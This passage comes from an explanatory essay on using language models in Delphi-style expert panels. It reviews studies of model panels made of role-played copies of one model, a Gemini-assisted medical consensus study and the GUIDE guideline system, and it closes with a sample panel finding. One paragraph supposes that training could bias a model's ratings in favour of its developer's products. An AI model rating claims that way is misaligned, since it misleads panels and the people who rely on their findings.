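A three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months, so some researchers have tried using language models to save expert time. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) replaces the whole panel with five copies of one model, each given a different role, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. The copies receive the same evidence and go through ordinary Delphi rounds, and another copy writes the summaries between rounds.

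Nobody knows the true probability that an attack on a particular hospital will succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the models on numbers that other researchers had measured. For three benchmarks of AI performance on cybersecurity tasks, they hid one AI system's success rate at a time and had the models estimate it from the remaining results. Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Using the average success rate of the other systems as the estimate gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the systems and benchmarks, the models' estimates lost most of their accuracy.

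The test is only weak evidence about Delphi itself, because it used a single round without feedback. Estimating a missing score from similar scores is also much easier than estimating the harm from systems nobody has built. The models' ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three human studies, this time with two rounds. In a study of malware, the GPT-5.1 estimates differed from those of one human panel by 5.0 points on average, while that panel differed from a second by 16.6. In a study of ransomware, the models came close to the human medians for probabilities but not for counts, such as the number of attackers. In a repeat of the ice-sheet study by Bamber and colleagues, the models' medians for 2050 under strong warming were about half the human median. The human answers are unverified too, so these comparisons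 can't show which answers were right.

The ransomware study also revealed a badly worded question. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and a typical payment of $550,000. Four of the five copies started by multiplying the two, although the question was only about the amount paid by victims who pay. Clearer wording removed most of the gap. An organiser could use a trial run like this to find ambiguous claims before experts see them.

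Rerunning the panel is also cheap. When Lorenz and Fritz added ice observations from after 2018, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. But the model's training data ended in September 2024, so people have to supply later evidence in the briefing.

### Why copies of one model are not independent

On the ransomware questions, estimates from different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and 0.5 after feedback. Estimates from the same role on different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 after feedback. In the malware study, replacing the specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the average estimates by at most 3.0 points.

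A role changes a model's instructions but not what it learned in training. If training left it with a false picture of how attackers work, every copy has the same false picture. Suppose the copies share a typical error of 10 points and each also has an unrelated random error of 2 points. The typical error of the average of *n* copies is

√(10² + 2²/*n*).

The typical error is 10.2 points for one copy and 10.0 for the average of a thousand. Averaging five different models with unrelated errors of the same total size would reduce it to 4.6 points. Real models would do less well, since companies train them on much of the same text. A unanimous panel of copies is therefore little better than a single opinion, as with the experts who all copied one colleague.

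AI safety panels have a further reason to be cautious about ratings from AI models, because the companies that make the leading models have an interest in the claims being rated. Training could influence how a model rates its developer's products. Organisers who use model ratings should report them separately for each developer's model and keep them out of the human totals.

### Combining language models with human experts

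Speed and Metwally kept human experts on the panel and added Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as an extra respondent and a source of evidence. They first tested whether the model could reproduce the conclusions of six published consensus documents, on subjects such as insomnia and concussion, when told to use only public evidence from before each one. They report full agreement on 38 of 40 items (95%) in their results but on 84% of 32 items in their discussion. Either figure may overstate the model's ability, because it may have learned the published conclusions in training, and telling it to ignore later evidence can't remove that knowledge.

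The two researchers then compared Gemini with a new panel of six sleep specialists on 20 statements. Gemini agreed or disagreed in line with the panel's majority on 19 of them. The exception was a class of sleeping pills, which Gemini endorsed without reservation based on short-term results, while the specialists worried about the lack of long-term data. In a later panel on endurance training, Gemini chose "neutral" or "unsure" much less often than the experts did. Only one facilitator judged how well the answers matched. Google funded the study and employed both researchers.

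*GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026) leaves more of the judgement to people. It describes a system that helps doctors update treatment guidelines. AI agents search for studies, screen them, extract the data and draft recommendations. Experts confirm the question and the review plan, can overrule the agents' assessments of the evidence, and make the final decision. At several stages two agents do the same work separately, and any disagreement goes to an expert.

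The researchers compared the system with existing British guidelines on eye disease, using 12 clinical questions. It found 89% of the studies included in the guidelines and matched 86% of their certainty ratings and 11 of their 12 recommendations. Each question took about 162 minutes, including 47 minutes of expert time. Performance also remained good on six sets of questions from after the model's training cutoff, which makes memorisation a less likely explanation for the results.

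The data extraction errors show the danger of relying on agreement between models. They made up about 2% of the data, and all of them were omitted numbers. The system called in an expert only when the two agents' answers differed, so nobody noticed these errors.

When Lin and colleagues removed both the experts and the cross-checking agents, the system found only 80% of the relevant studies and matched 69% of the certainty ratings. Because both were removed together, we can't tell how much of the loss came from removing the experts. In a live test, reviewers preferred a GUIDE-assisted recommendation on artificial eye lenses to one from ten years earlier, but that is a weak test. Their ratings of the GUIDE-assisted recommendation did not differ significantly from their ratings of an update by people alone, which took much longer.

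AI safety panels could copy this division of labour. Language models could watch for trigger events, collect new studies, draft summaries of the evidence and test the wording of claims, while people check the work and give the ratings. The models' output would probably need more checking than in medicine, because much of the evidence on AI appears in company reports without a standard format.

### A finding with an expiry date

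The entry below shows how a panel could publish a finding on help for novices. The ratings are invented, but the evidence comes from the trial by Hong and colleagues.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Access to the leading public language models makes novices more likely to complete a typical laboratory task than internet access alone |
| Models covered | Those on public release on 1 October 2026 |
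| Confidence | 5 out of 9 (middle half of ratings 3 to 7) |
| Importance | 8 out of 9 (7 to 9) |
| Evidence | One randomised trial of 153 novices with mid-2025 models, which estimated 1.42 times the success rate (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |
| Date of rating | October 2026 |
| Expiry | April 2027 |
| Reopens early if | A randomised trial with at least 500 novices and models from 2026 or later reports results, whichever group does better |

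If novices completed the core sequence as rarely as before, researchers would miss a doubling of the odds about a third of the time, even in a trial with 500 novices. The panel should therefore reopen the finding whether or not the new result is statistically significant.

If no such trial appears by April 2027, the members would rate the claim again for the models then available. Those who rely mainly on the 2025 trial might become less confident, because its results would be even less applicable to the new models. Others might become more confident because they expect newer models to give better help. The organisers should keep the October ratings online beside the new ones and ask everyone who changed their rating whether they did so because of new evidence or only because the models were newer.
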